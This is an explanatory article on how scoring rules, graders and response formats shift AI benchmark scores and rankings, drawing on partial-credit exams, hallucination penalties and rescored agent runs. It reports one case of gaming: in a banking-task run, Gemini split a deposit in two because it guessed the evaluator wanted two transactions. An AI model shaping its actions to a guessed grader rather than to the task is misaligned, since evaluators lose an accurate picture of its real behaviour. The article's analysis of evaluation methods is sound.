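# How scoring rubrics and response formats change the results of AI evaluations

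## What a score matrix is and how scoring choices fill it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to compare them. The results usually end up in a score matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a score in each cell. In many published matrices, each column is instead a whole benchmark, and each cell holds a model's average score over all the items in that benchmark.

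*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles a matrix of benchmark averages from company announcements and public leaderboards. It covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells. Those scores may come from evaluations that used different prompts, amounts of reasoning, harnesses (the software that runs a model through a test) and judges of the answers, so the models may account for only part of the difference between two scores.

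Averages make this hard to check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses them because item-level results are often unavailable, and acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight in the analysis, even though no model's answers had changed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the individual results. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses and allows several scores for each one, because a response alone does not determine its score.

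### From one item to one cell

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping work, describes one task in detail. The model receives the files of a fictional law firm at the end of December. It must reconcile the ledger of costs the firm has advanced to its clients and find any costs it has booked wrongly. The model replies with a written message, which is a free response format; in a fixed format, it would pick from given options. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made 41 tool calls, then reported that the ledger balanced and that three entries worth $2,950 needed a new label.

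Benchek and colleagues then grade the message with a model grader, a second language model that scores the first one's response. A program grader, code that matches answers exactly or runs tests on them, would work poorly on free prose. They give the model grader the task, the final message and one criterion at a time, but no record of how the first model worked. The criteria come from a rubric, a written list of 24 yes-or-no entries that accountants drew up for this task. One requires the response to state that certain attorney fees total 23,500 dollars.

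The message met 11 of the 24 criteria. A scoring rule combines these results into one score. The rule here takes the fraction of criteria met, so the message scored 45.8%. Under a rule that requires every criterion to be met, it would have scored zero. The accountants had built the task around the $23,500 that the firm had booked as an expense but should have capitalised. The model missed that error, so an employer might well consider zero the fairer score.

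The scoring procedure consists of the response format, grader, rubric and scoring rule, and each varies across evaluations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, with coverage ending in 2024. Free response appeared in 46.4% of them and multiple choice in 40.0%, with some benchmarks using both. Exact matching appeared in 81.3% and model graders in 17.1%. Even multiple-choice answers can be scored in different ways. On the leaderboard that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) analyses, the software takes the option letter to which a model assigns the highest probability, so no model ever fails to answer. An evaluator who had models write out their choice would have to decide how to score a missing or garbled letter.

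### The formulas

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, supply a convenient notation. An item has $N$ checks, and $r_i$ is 1 if the response passes check $i$ and 0 if it fails. The scoring rule is a function $f$ that gives the item's score, $S = f(r_1, \dots, r_N)$. All-pass scoring multiplies the results:

$$S_{\text{all-pass}} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

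A single failed check makes the product zero. Partial credit is any score between zero and full marks for a response that meets some of the criteria. Its simplest form is the fraction of checks passed:

$$S_{\text{fraction}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Three passes out of four give a score of 0.75. A threshold rule instead awards a full pass once the fraction of passes reaches a cutoff, such as one half.

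Scoring schemes that give partial credit can also subtract points for errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) multiplies the points for a criterion by 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (100/7) × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 35.71 points out of 100. A total below zero counts as zero. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, has no such floor because it would hide the mistakes that the test's negative items are meant to catch. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the score for an agent's work by a safety term, so a single forbidden action reduces the whole score to zero.

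These rules score one attempt. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so a benchmark score also needs a rule for attempts, and the most common is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at an item is a full success, averaged over items. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate it from repeated runs. With $M$ items, $R$ runs of each, and $c_j$ successes on item $j$:

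$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{c_j}{R}$$

Many evaluators set $R$ to 1, which saves compute but makes the results noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 software repairs, and each agent's single-run estimates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With repeated attempts, evaluators can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluators who confuse checks with attempts by entering the test cases of a single submission into the pass@k formula as if each were a new attempt.

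### An order that reverses

Suppose that two models attempt three tasks once each, and that every task has four checks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | All-pass score | Fraction of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2/3 (0.67) | 8/12 (0.67) |
| Model B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 9/12 (0.75) |

On the same answers, all-pass scoring puts A far ahead, while scoring by the fraction of checks passed puts B ahead. A threshold of three checks would give B a perfect score. The order reverses because A's successes are concentrated in tasks where it passes every check, while B's are spread evenly across tasks. If both models had spread their successes in the same way, the first two rules would most likely have ranked them in the same order and differed only in the scores they gave.

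The right rule depends on how the work will be used. A is worth more if one failed check makes the work useless, but B probably saves more time if a person is going to finish it anyway.

### What a change of scoring does to the matrix

In real score matrices, scoring choices can shift scores together, change the order of models, turn differences into ties, and change the correlations between columns. Each of these effects harms a different use of the matrix.

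A joint shift, in which all the models' scores move together, matters least to someone who only wants to pick the best model. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. An agent passes a task if its overall score reaches 85% and no component of the work falls below a minimum. Raising the cutoff from 75% to 95% reduced the share of passing runs from 53.86% to 7.38%, but the order of the agents mostly held. A joint shift causes problems when the score is read as an amount, as in a claim that agents complete half of such tasks, a minimum score for deployment, or a comparison with people graded under another rule.

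A change in scoring can shift some models' scores more than others', which also changes the gaps between them. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares a strict and a relaxed version of one composite score. Relaxing it added 0.06 points for OpenAI's o3-deep-research, 4.59 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.65 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between first and last shrank from about 23 points to about 11.

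When the inequality is larger, the models change places, and the choice of model depends on the rule. In Huang and colleagues' data, the agent that combines the Qwen Code harness with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranks 17th of 19 by mean score but eighth by pass rate. At every cutoff they tried, it passes more tasks than the agent just above it in the mean-score ranking, so its failures must score very low. This is probably because an output in the wrong file format earns zero on every component, which lowers a mean much more than a pass rate. On the accounting tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on criteria met, 52.6% to 51.5%, but loses on pass@1, 7.7% to 8.4%. That reversal deserves less attention because the gap in criteria met is within the noise.

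Tied scores hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5 both have a pass@1 of 4.1% on the accounting tasks, yet Opus meets 48.0% of the criteria and Grok 40.8%, a difference that Benchek and colleagues find statistically significant. Under their strictest measure, success in all eight attempts, five of the nine models score exactly zero. Models that a benchmark cannot separate statistically form a tier, and a coarse scoring rule can merge tiers that a finer one keeps separate. This makes it harder for buyers to choose between close competitors and for developers to tell whether a new version is better. Ties also limit the analysis of single items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which works with scores of 0 and 1, drops every item on which all models score the same, because it carries no information about their differences.

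Finally, scoring choices can change how columns relate to each other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use correlations between benchmark scores to predict the missing cells of their matrix, with a median error of 4.6 points. This method assumes that a column keeps its relation to the others. An all-pass rule that reduces most of a column to zero leaves little variation to correlate with other columns, and a model grader that favors one writing style could make two unrelated columns look alike. The same problems can affect composite scores. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), compressing a leaderboard into a single number assumes that each benchmark measures roughly one thing and that the totals are comparable signs of a few underlying abilities.

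### What the score is supposed to measure

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability or tendency a test is meant to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so a score is only evidence about it. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems with a short free response, and the score comes from exact matching.

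Scoring can distort a construct by rewarding something irrelevant to it. Of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% require a structured output such as JSON, a data format that is hard for some models to produce. A mathematics score that depends on valid JSON partly measures formatting. Style may distort scores in a similar way. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports that model graders' rubric scores still differed between the tested models after controlling for the task and whether the final result passed. The differences could reflect undeserved credit for presentation or deserved credit for sound analysis that led to a failed result. The paper calls for expert audits to determine which explanation is correct.

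A score can also have the opposite distortion, leaving out something it should measure. Ye and colleagues gave a model grader the full transcripts of agents at work, along with the code of their own grading system, and it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the system had found. Adding the server logs did not help, because the system's advantage came from running fixed checks on the agent's actions. A safety score from that model grader alone would omit a good part of the conduct it was meant to cover.

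Whether a feature is a distortion depends on what the test is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues give a zero for a wrong file format, which is plausibly appropriate because they want to know whether a user receives work that is ready to use. The same rule would be out of place in a test of web research.

Two scoring procedures can disagree without either being wrong if they measure different constructs. In the overall results of Ye and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best average score, 81.4% against 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus leads on the share of tasks passed in all three attempts, 70.4% against 67.8%. The first measures average quality and the second measures dependability, and a buyer may care about either. When two procedures claim to measure the same construct, a disagreement means there is error or noise in at least one of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually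 Measure* (2026) compares its own results with those of HELM, a public evaluation suite, item by item. The two agree closely on whether a model answered correctly on GSM8K but differ substantially on some other benchmarks. The scores alone often don't show whether a disagreement comes from different constructs or from error, so researchers check whether a test agrees with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and diverges from tests of different ones (discriminant validity).

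### Two statistics for comparing scores

Rank correlation measures how far two sets of scores put the same models in the same order. It ignores the size of the scores. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly reversed orders, and a value near 0 means no consistent relation. The usual version is Spearman's, which for $n$ models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

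where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbours among five models swap places, $\rho$ is 0.9. Kendall's version, tau, counts pairs instead: it takes the share of pairs in the same order and subtracts the share in the opposite order. The same swap affects one pair of ten, so tau is 0.8. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, reports a tau of at least 0.944 after changes to the weights of its criteria, with no model moving by more than one place.

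Two scoring methods can correlate highly overall even when switching between them changes an individual agent's rank enough to matter. In the data of Huang and colleagues, mean score and pass rate correlate at 0.902, even with the agent that moves nine places included. A grader can also rank results better than another while its scores are further from the true ones. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two model graders on simulated shopping tasks with known true scores. One ranks the results better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.410 against 0.370, but the other's scores are more accurate, with an average error of 0.288 against 0.336 on a scale from 0 to 1.

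Agreement corrected for chance applies to graders. Two graders who mark criteria as met or unmet will agree on many of them by luck, and on nearly all of them if almost every criterion is unmet. The statistic kappa removes this share:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The accounting experts in Benchek and colleagues' study agreed on 92.8% of their judgements. They marked about half the criteria as met, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 0.857. If they had marked only 5% as met, chance agreement would have been 90.5%, and the same 92.8% would have given a kappa of about 0.24.

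A natural way to judge a model grader is to compare its agreement with people to the agreement among people. On rubric scores, Huang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, of 0.628 between their grader and people and 0.642 between the people themselves. *MA-Bench* reports 0.54 for its grader and an average of 0.43 for the experts. A model grader that agrees with people this well may still be affected by whatever makes the people disagree.

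Kappa also gives little information about whether a grader's errors raise or lower scores, which is needed to correct a score for the grader's error rates. Of 1,687 criteria, the accounting grader credited 28 that the experts had refused and refused 21 that they had credited. These errors nearly cancel, and the average score rises by 0.4 points. If all 49 errors had been undeserved credit, kappa would have stayed at about 0.94 and the average would have risen by 2.9 points.

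## Vietnam's school-leaving exam: credit that rises faster than correct answers

In 2025 Vietnam's education ministry introduced a scoring rule for part of the National High School Graduation Examination that falls between scoring by the fraction of checks passed and all-pass scoring. That year 1.13 million candidates sat the exam. Each question in this part has four statements, which candidates mark true or false. One correct judgement earns 0.10 points, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.50 and all four earn 1.00. Most subjects have four such questions, worth 4 of the exam's 10 points. The other points come from four-option questions and, in some subjects, short written answers.

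Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, turned these exams into a benchmark and scored AI models as the ministry scores candidates. Benchmarks built from human exams often replace the official marking scheme with plain accuracy, and the study measures how this changes the results. Its main statistic is the shortfall, which is proportional credit minus official credit. If a candidate judges $a$ of the four statements correctly and $L(a)$ is the official credit, the shortfall on that question is $0.25a - L(a)$.

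| Correct statements | Official credit | Proportional credit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The fourth correct statement adds as much credit as the first three together. A model's overall shortfall is the average over its $Q$ questions:

$$SF = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(0.25\,a_q - L(a_q)\right)$$

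This is zero only if the model gets every question entirely right or entirely wrong.

### What a guesser earns

Someone who flips a coin for each statement can produce 16 equally likely patterns of right and wrong judgements. One pattern has no correct judgements, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. The expected credit is

$$\frac{1(0) + 4(0.10) + 6(0.25) + 4(0.50) + 1(1.00)}{16} = \frac{4.90}{16} = 0.30625$$

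Random guessing earns an average of 0.25 marks on a one-mark, four-option question and 22.5% more, about 0.306, in the new format. Guessing in the new format would earn 0.50 under proportional credit and 1/16 under all-pass scoring. Chance level therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the number of options. For example, an average of 0.45 on these questions is below chance under proportional credit but well above it under the official rule.

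Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the chance level for a whole exam ranges from 19.75% of the marks in mathematics to 27.25% in five other subjects. Mathematics is lowest because many of its marks are for short answers, which a guesser will miss. The five other subjects have no short answers, only 24 four-option questions and four true/false questions.

A blind guesser can do better than flipping a coin, because the answer keys are unbalanced. In mathematics, the first statement was true in all 96 questions whose keys the researchers had, and in Geography 2026 the last statement was true in only 14% of questions. To test whether a guesser could exploit this, the researchers found the fixed string of four answers that scored best on 19 exams and applied it to the twentieth, repeating this for each exam. The best string was always true, true, false, false. It scored between 11.07% and 24.25%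 of an exam's total marks, compared with 12.25% for coin-flipping on this part, and beat coin-flipping on 18 of the 20 exams.

### Eight models under the official rule

The benchmark has 632 items from 21 exams in 11 subjects, set in 2025 and 2026. It includes 84 of the true/false questions, with 336 statements in total. Nguyen and colleagues gave eight models one item at a time, in Vietnamese. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and five were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the models' results on the true/false questions, with credit and shortfall per question.

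| Model | Statements correct | Official credit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

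Compared with proportional credit, the official rule lowers every score, and weak models' scores the most. This widens the gap between first and last place from 0.217 to 0.352. The ranking stays the same except that Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-27B swap places, so the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98.

Across the eight models Nguyen and colleagues tested, less accurate models tended to have a larger shortfall (rank correlation about −0.90), so their conclusion that accuracy does not predict the shortfall seems too strong. Accuracy fails to predict it only between models with similar accuracy, where the grouping of errors matters. At Sonnet 5's accuracy, a model could earn from 0.869 per question, if its errors were spread across many questions, to 0.932, if they were concentrated in a few.

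Sonnet 5 is near the bottom of that range. If every statement had the same independent chance of a correct judgement, a model with its accuracy would score about 0.876, close to the 0.881 it got. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.884, compared with 0.860 by the same calculation, so its errors are more concentrated in particular questions. This may partly reflect response failures rather than gaps in knowledge. The researchers capped the open-weight models' responses at 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Six responses from those models hit the cap or were unreadable, and scored nothing. These failures affected two of the 84 true/false questions. A response that scores nothing loses all four statements, which lowers accuracy but adds no shortfall.

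Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-27B change order between the two measures, but the gap is too small to rank them. Sonnet leads by three correct statements out of 336 and trails by about a quarter of a point out of 84. One more correct statement, in a question where it already had three, would add half a point and put it ahead. If the questions are treated as a sample, the standard error of each model's average score per question is roughly 0.03, about ten times the gap between the averages. The two models belong in the same tier, and so do Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

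### Percentiles and mixed rules

The ministry publishes how many candidates received each mark, so Nguyen and colleagues can rank a model among the people who sat the same exam. On the 2025 History exam, which 481,293 candidates took, Qwen3.5-27B's official mark puts it at the 77th percentile, but it would have ranked at the 90th with proportional credit.

The drop of thirteen places, the study's most striking result, comes from mixing two marking rules in one comparison. The candidates' marks all come from the official rule, so the 90th percentile compares a leniently marked model with strictly marked people. If the candidates had received proportional credit too, their marks would also have risen, and the model might have gained few places or none. Nobody can check this from the published records, which contain only counts of total marks. Mixing the rules is a serious error in a benchmark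 meant to compare models with people, and a common one if benchmark builders routinely discard marking schemes.

The effect of the scoring rule also varies by exam. Qwen3.5-27B scored a perfect 10 on Mathematics 2025, so the choice of rule could not affect its mark. History 2025 was its weakest exam relative to the candidates. Near the middle of the distribution, a small change in credit can look large, because a quarter of a point shifts a mark by several percentile places.

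### Eleven correct answers, two marks

Nguyen and colleagues give an example from Biology 2026, where the fixed string matched Qwen3.5-27B at 11 correct judgements out of 16. The model had 3, 2, 3 and 3 correct on the four questions, while the string had 2, 4, 1 and 4. Their official marks were

$$\text{Model: } 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75$$

$$\text{String: } 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 2.35$$

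Proportional credit would have given both 2.75. The official rule gave the higher mark to a string of answers chosen without reading the exam.

This kind of luck is not very rare. The string's pattern is the right answer to 14.5% of the questions, compared with the 6.25% expected if the keys were balanced. If matches are independent, the string should get at least two of an exam's four questions fully right on about one exam in ten. Nguyen and colleagues found four cases in which a model and the string got the same number of statements right on an exam but received different marks.

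### Is the official rule the more valid one?

The best-known defence of a rule like this is that partial knowledge is unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues describe such a rule as a way for an institution to withhold credit for knowledge it cannot rely on. The official rule is the only correct one for working out what mark the ministry would give a model.

The scoring can also be defended on the basis of guessing, although the study doesn't make this argument. If a candidate knows the answer to some statements and flips a coin for the others, the expected credit is as follows.

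| Statements known | Official rule | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.306 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A candidate who knows three statements and guesses the fourth has an expected score of 0.75, or three quarters of the marks. The official rule looks harsh when judged by correct answers, but the expected score is roughly proportional to knowledge and somewhat generous to candidates who know little. Credit proportional to correct answers gives everyone who guesses more marks than their knowledge warrants. On this account, the official rule is the better measure of how much a candidate knows, even though it still gives a complete guesser more than a four-option question does.

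The defence weakens when the test-taker is a language model. It depends on candidates either knowing whether a statement is true or guessing at random, but a model may have a false belief that makes it wrong more often than random guessing would. A mark is also informative about a person partly because people who do well on one part of a syllabus tend to have other abilities as well, and this may not be true of models. Across 18 exams, the rank correlation between the candidates' average marks and Qwen3.5-27B's marks was 0.04, while the correlation between Qwen3.5-27B's marks and GPT-5.5's was 0.86. Candidates found Mathematics 2025 the hardest, with an average mark of 4.78, but Qwen3.5-27B made no mistakes on it.

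The fraction correct directly measures what share of biology statements a model judges correctly, with 0.50 as chance level. The official mark is relevant to certification. Because each exam has only four questions, a few complete successes can dominate the official mark, as the Biology example shows, and a single exam is weak evidence under either rule.

### Deducting points for wrong answers

Under the Vietnamese rule, each additional correct answer adds credit and wrong answers are not penalized, so a candidate should always guess rather than leave a blank. Most AI benchmarks also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented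 facts.

The alternative is to deduct points for errors. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer earns 0. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

from answering. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With no deduction, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. A deduction of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%. To set a threshold of $t$, an evaluator deducts $\lambda = t/(1-t)$ points, which is 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula yields 3.) On a four-option question, a deduction of one third of a point reduces the expected value of a blind guess to zero.

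Exams for people have long used such deductions. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT. They propose that AI benchmarks do the same and state the threshold in the instructions, because when a model should decline depends on the penalty. One model could then be best at every setting, whereas without a stated threshold, a model that declines often will win under a high penalty and one that rarely declines will win under a low penalty.

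They also argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why language models hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and guessing raises the score. The mathematics is sound, but it only shows what a score-maximising test-taker should do, not how much of real models' behaviour comes from grading. Models from developers who compete on the same leaderboards now differ greatly in how often they guess, so the incentive cannot be decisive.

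### How a deduction reorders models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows those differences. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it to measure what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 free-response questions, and the company runs each question once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

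The leaderboard page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three scores for the same responses. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, with no deduction for declining, which implies a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. If accuracy is $A$ and the hallucination rate is $H$, both as fractions, the net score is

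$$100 \times \left[A - H(1 - A)\right]$$

The deduction for wrong answers reverses the order of two leading models in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 48. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. The article gives no accuracy for Opus, but the model's 50% hallucination rate and net score imply about 65%. Opus was also wrong on about 17% of all questions, compared with about 5% for Carbon.

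By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Its lead in accuracy was large enough to keep it first on net score with a deduction of 1 per wrong answer, but it would lose first place under a larger deduction. The last column below applies a deduction of 9, the penalty for a 90% threshold, to the same responses. Its figures are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

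| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score (deduction of 1) | Deduction of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 30 |

Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, has the lowest accuracy of the four but the highest score under the heaviest deduction. At a deduction of 3, Fable, Carbon and Argon would be within about two points of each other. These recalculations are limited because they hold the responses fixed. A model told that it would lose 9 points for an error might decline far more often, and only a new run with the penalty in the instructions could show how well it chose which questions to answer.

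Deductions can also separate models with the same accuracy. Soon after the benchmark's launch in November 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 were both 39% accurate, but GPT-5.1's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Under the formula above, GPT-5.1 scores about −10 and Grok 4 about zero.

### Knowledge and willingness to answer

A score that deducts points for wrong answers depends on both how much a model knows and how readily it answers, so two models with identical knowledge can get different net scores if one declines whenever it is unsure. That difference is a method effect in a test of knowledge alone, but it is part of what is being measured in a test of whether users can rely on a model's answers.

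When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave a similar reason for limiting the deduction to factual questions. It argued that a model should never make up a fact, but a failed attempt at a new software feature may still be useful. Ideally, the deduction should reflect the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user. They prefer an openly stated threshold, even an arbitrary one.

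The hallucination rate is a poor substitute for a net score because its denominator shrinks as a model learns more. Fable 5.2's rate works out to about 57%, although it answers only about 12% of the questions wrongly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Fable 5.2 is more accurate.

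In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, and it does not use the net score. With those weights, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each gain about ten index points from the benchmark, although their net scores are 13 points apart.

Evaluators can also offer abstention in a fixed response format. Artificial Analysis includes in another of its indexes a set of multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. A finer method is to ask for a probability along with each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $c$, the expected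 penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to $c$ is $2(c-p)$, so the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The evaluator then doesn't need to set a threshold, and users can apply their own. But people rarely want a probability attached to every fact, and Kalai and colleagues point out that it would sound unnatural for a model to give someone's birthday with a certainty of 1 in 365.

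## Rescoring the same agent runs: pass or fail, partial credit, and credit beyond the reference

The recalculation of the AA-Omniscience scores used the same model responses and changed only the deduction for errors. Researchers can rescore agent runs the same way if they have stored the result of every check on every run. Because the runs and the grader's verdicts stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the scoring rule.

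Rescoring a run requires more than its final score, because a zero under all-pass scoring can mean that the run failed one check or all of them. Krsteski and colleagues had results from several checks per task for only three of the 30 benchmarks in Messier. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks that makes rescoring easy. Each rubric criterion has a severity that is hidden from the model grader, so the researchers can apply any scoring rule to the stored verdicts without grading again.

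As with AA-Omniscience, rescoring fixed responses does not show how behaviour might change under a different rule. In one run of *Bank-World*, a benchmark of 50 simulated banking tasks (Rupawalla, 2026), Google's Gemini considered posting a single credit of 204 dollars, then reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and posted credits of 121 and 83 dollars instead. The task did not require two deposits, and the split did no harm, but Gemini would have acted differently if it had made a different guess about the grading.

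### Three benchmarks under three rules

Krsteski and colleagues rescored agent runs on HarveyAI-Lab (legal tasks), τ²-bench (simulated customer service) and TheAgentCompany (simulated office work). They compared all-pass scoring with the fraction of checks passed and with a threshold of half the checks. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the agents' all-pass scores and their average fraction of checks passed.

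| Benchmark | Agents | Checks per task | All-pass | Fraction passed | Half or more passed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | about 60 | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.28% | 0.975 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | about 3 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | about 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |

Rescoring the same runs changes the scores enormously but hardly changes the ranking. On the legal tasks, 8.2% of runs passed at least 80% of their checks but still scored zero under pass-or-fail scoring, nearly 50 such runs for every success.

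The correlations are weaker evidence of a stable order than they look, because only five agents attempted the legal tasks, once each. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 means that one pair tied under one of the rules and no pair reversed order. The agents (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) also differ so much in ability that most sensible rules would rank them in the same order. They attempted 1,000 tasks, so the all-pass order rests on fewer than ten successes in total.

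The perfect correlation on τ²-bench is partly due to how few checks its tasks have. There are 558 checks for 375 tasks, so at least half the tasks have only one check, and all three rules give those tasks the same score. TheAgentCompany offers the best test because it has the most agents, but a correlation of 0.986 among 18 agents is still consistent with seven pairs of adjacently ranked agents swapping places. Krsteski and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptions of these runs, not as general estimates.

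### How all-pass scores fall as checks multiply

The all-pass score is 90% as high as the average fraction of checks passed on τ²-bench, 44% as high on TheAgentCompany and less than 1% as high on HarveyAI-Lab, so the relative loss grows with the number of checks per task. The tasks and agents also differ, but we would expect a steep fall from the number of checks alone, because a response that passes each of $N$ checks independently with probability $q$ passes all of them with probability $q^N$.

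| Chance of passing each check | 1 check | 3 checks | 10 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 55% |

Real failures cluster in particular runs and tasks, so all-pass scores fall more slowly than they would if the checks were independent. On TheAgentCompany, three independent checks, each with a 34% chance of passing, would give an all-pass score of about 4%, but the agents scored 15%.

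The exponent also changes which models the score can separate. With 60 checks, raising $q$ from 95% to 96% almost doubles the all-pass score, from 4.6% to 8.6%, while raising it from 50% to 60% has no visible effect. All-pass scoring therefore separates the strongest models but gives the rest scores near zero. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports both scores for 28 models on 120 private tasks from Harvey's legal benchmark. Most met a majority of the criteria, but 13 passed no tasks.

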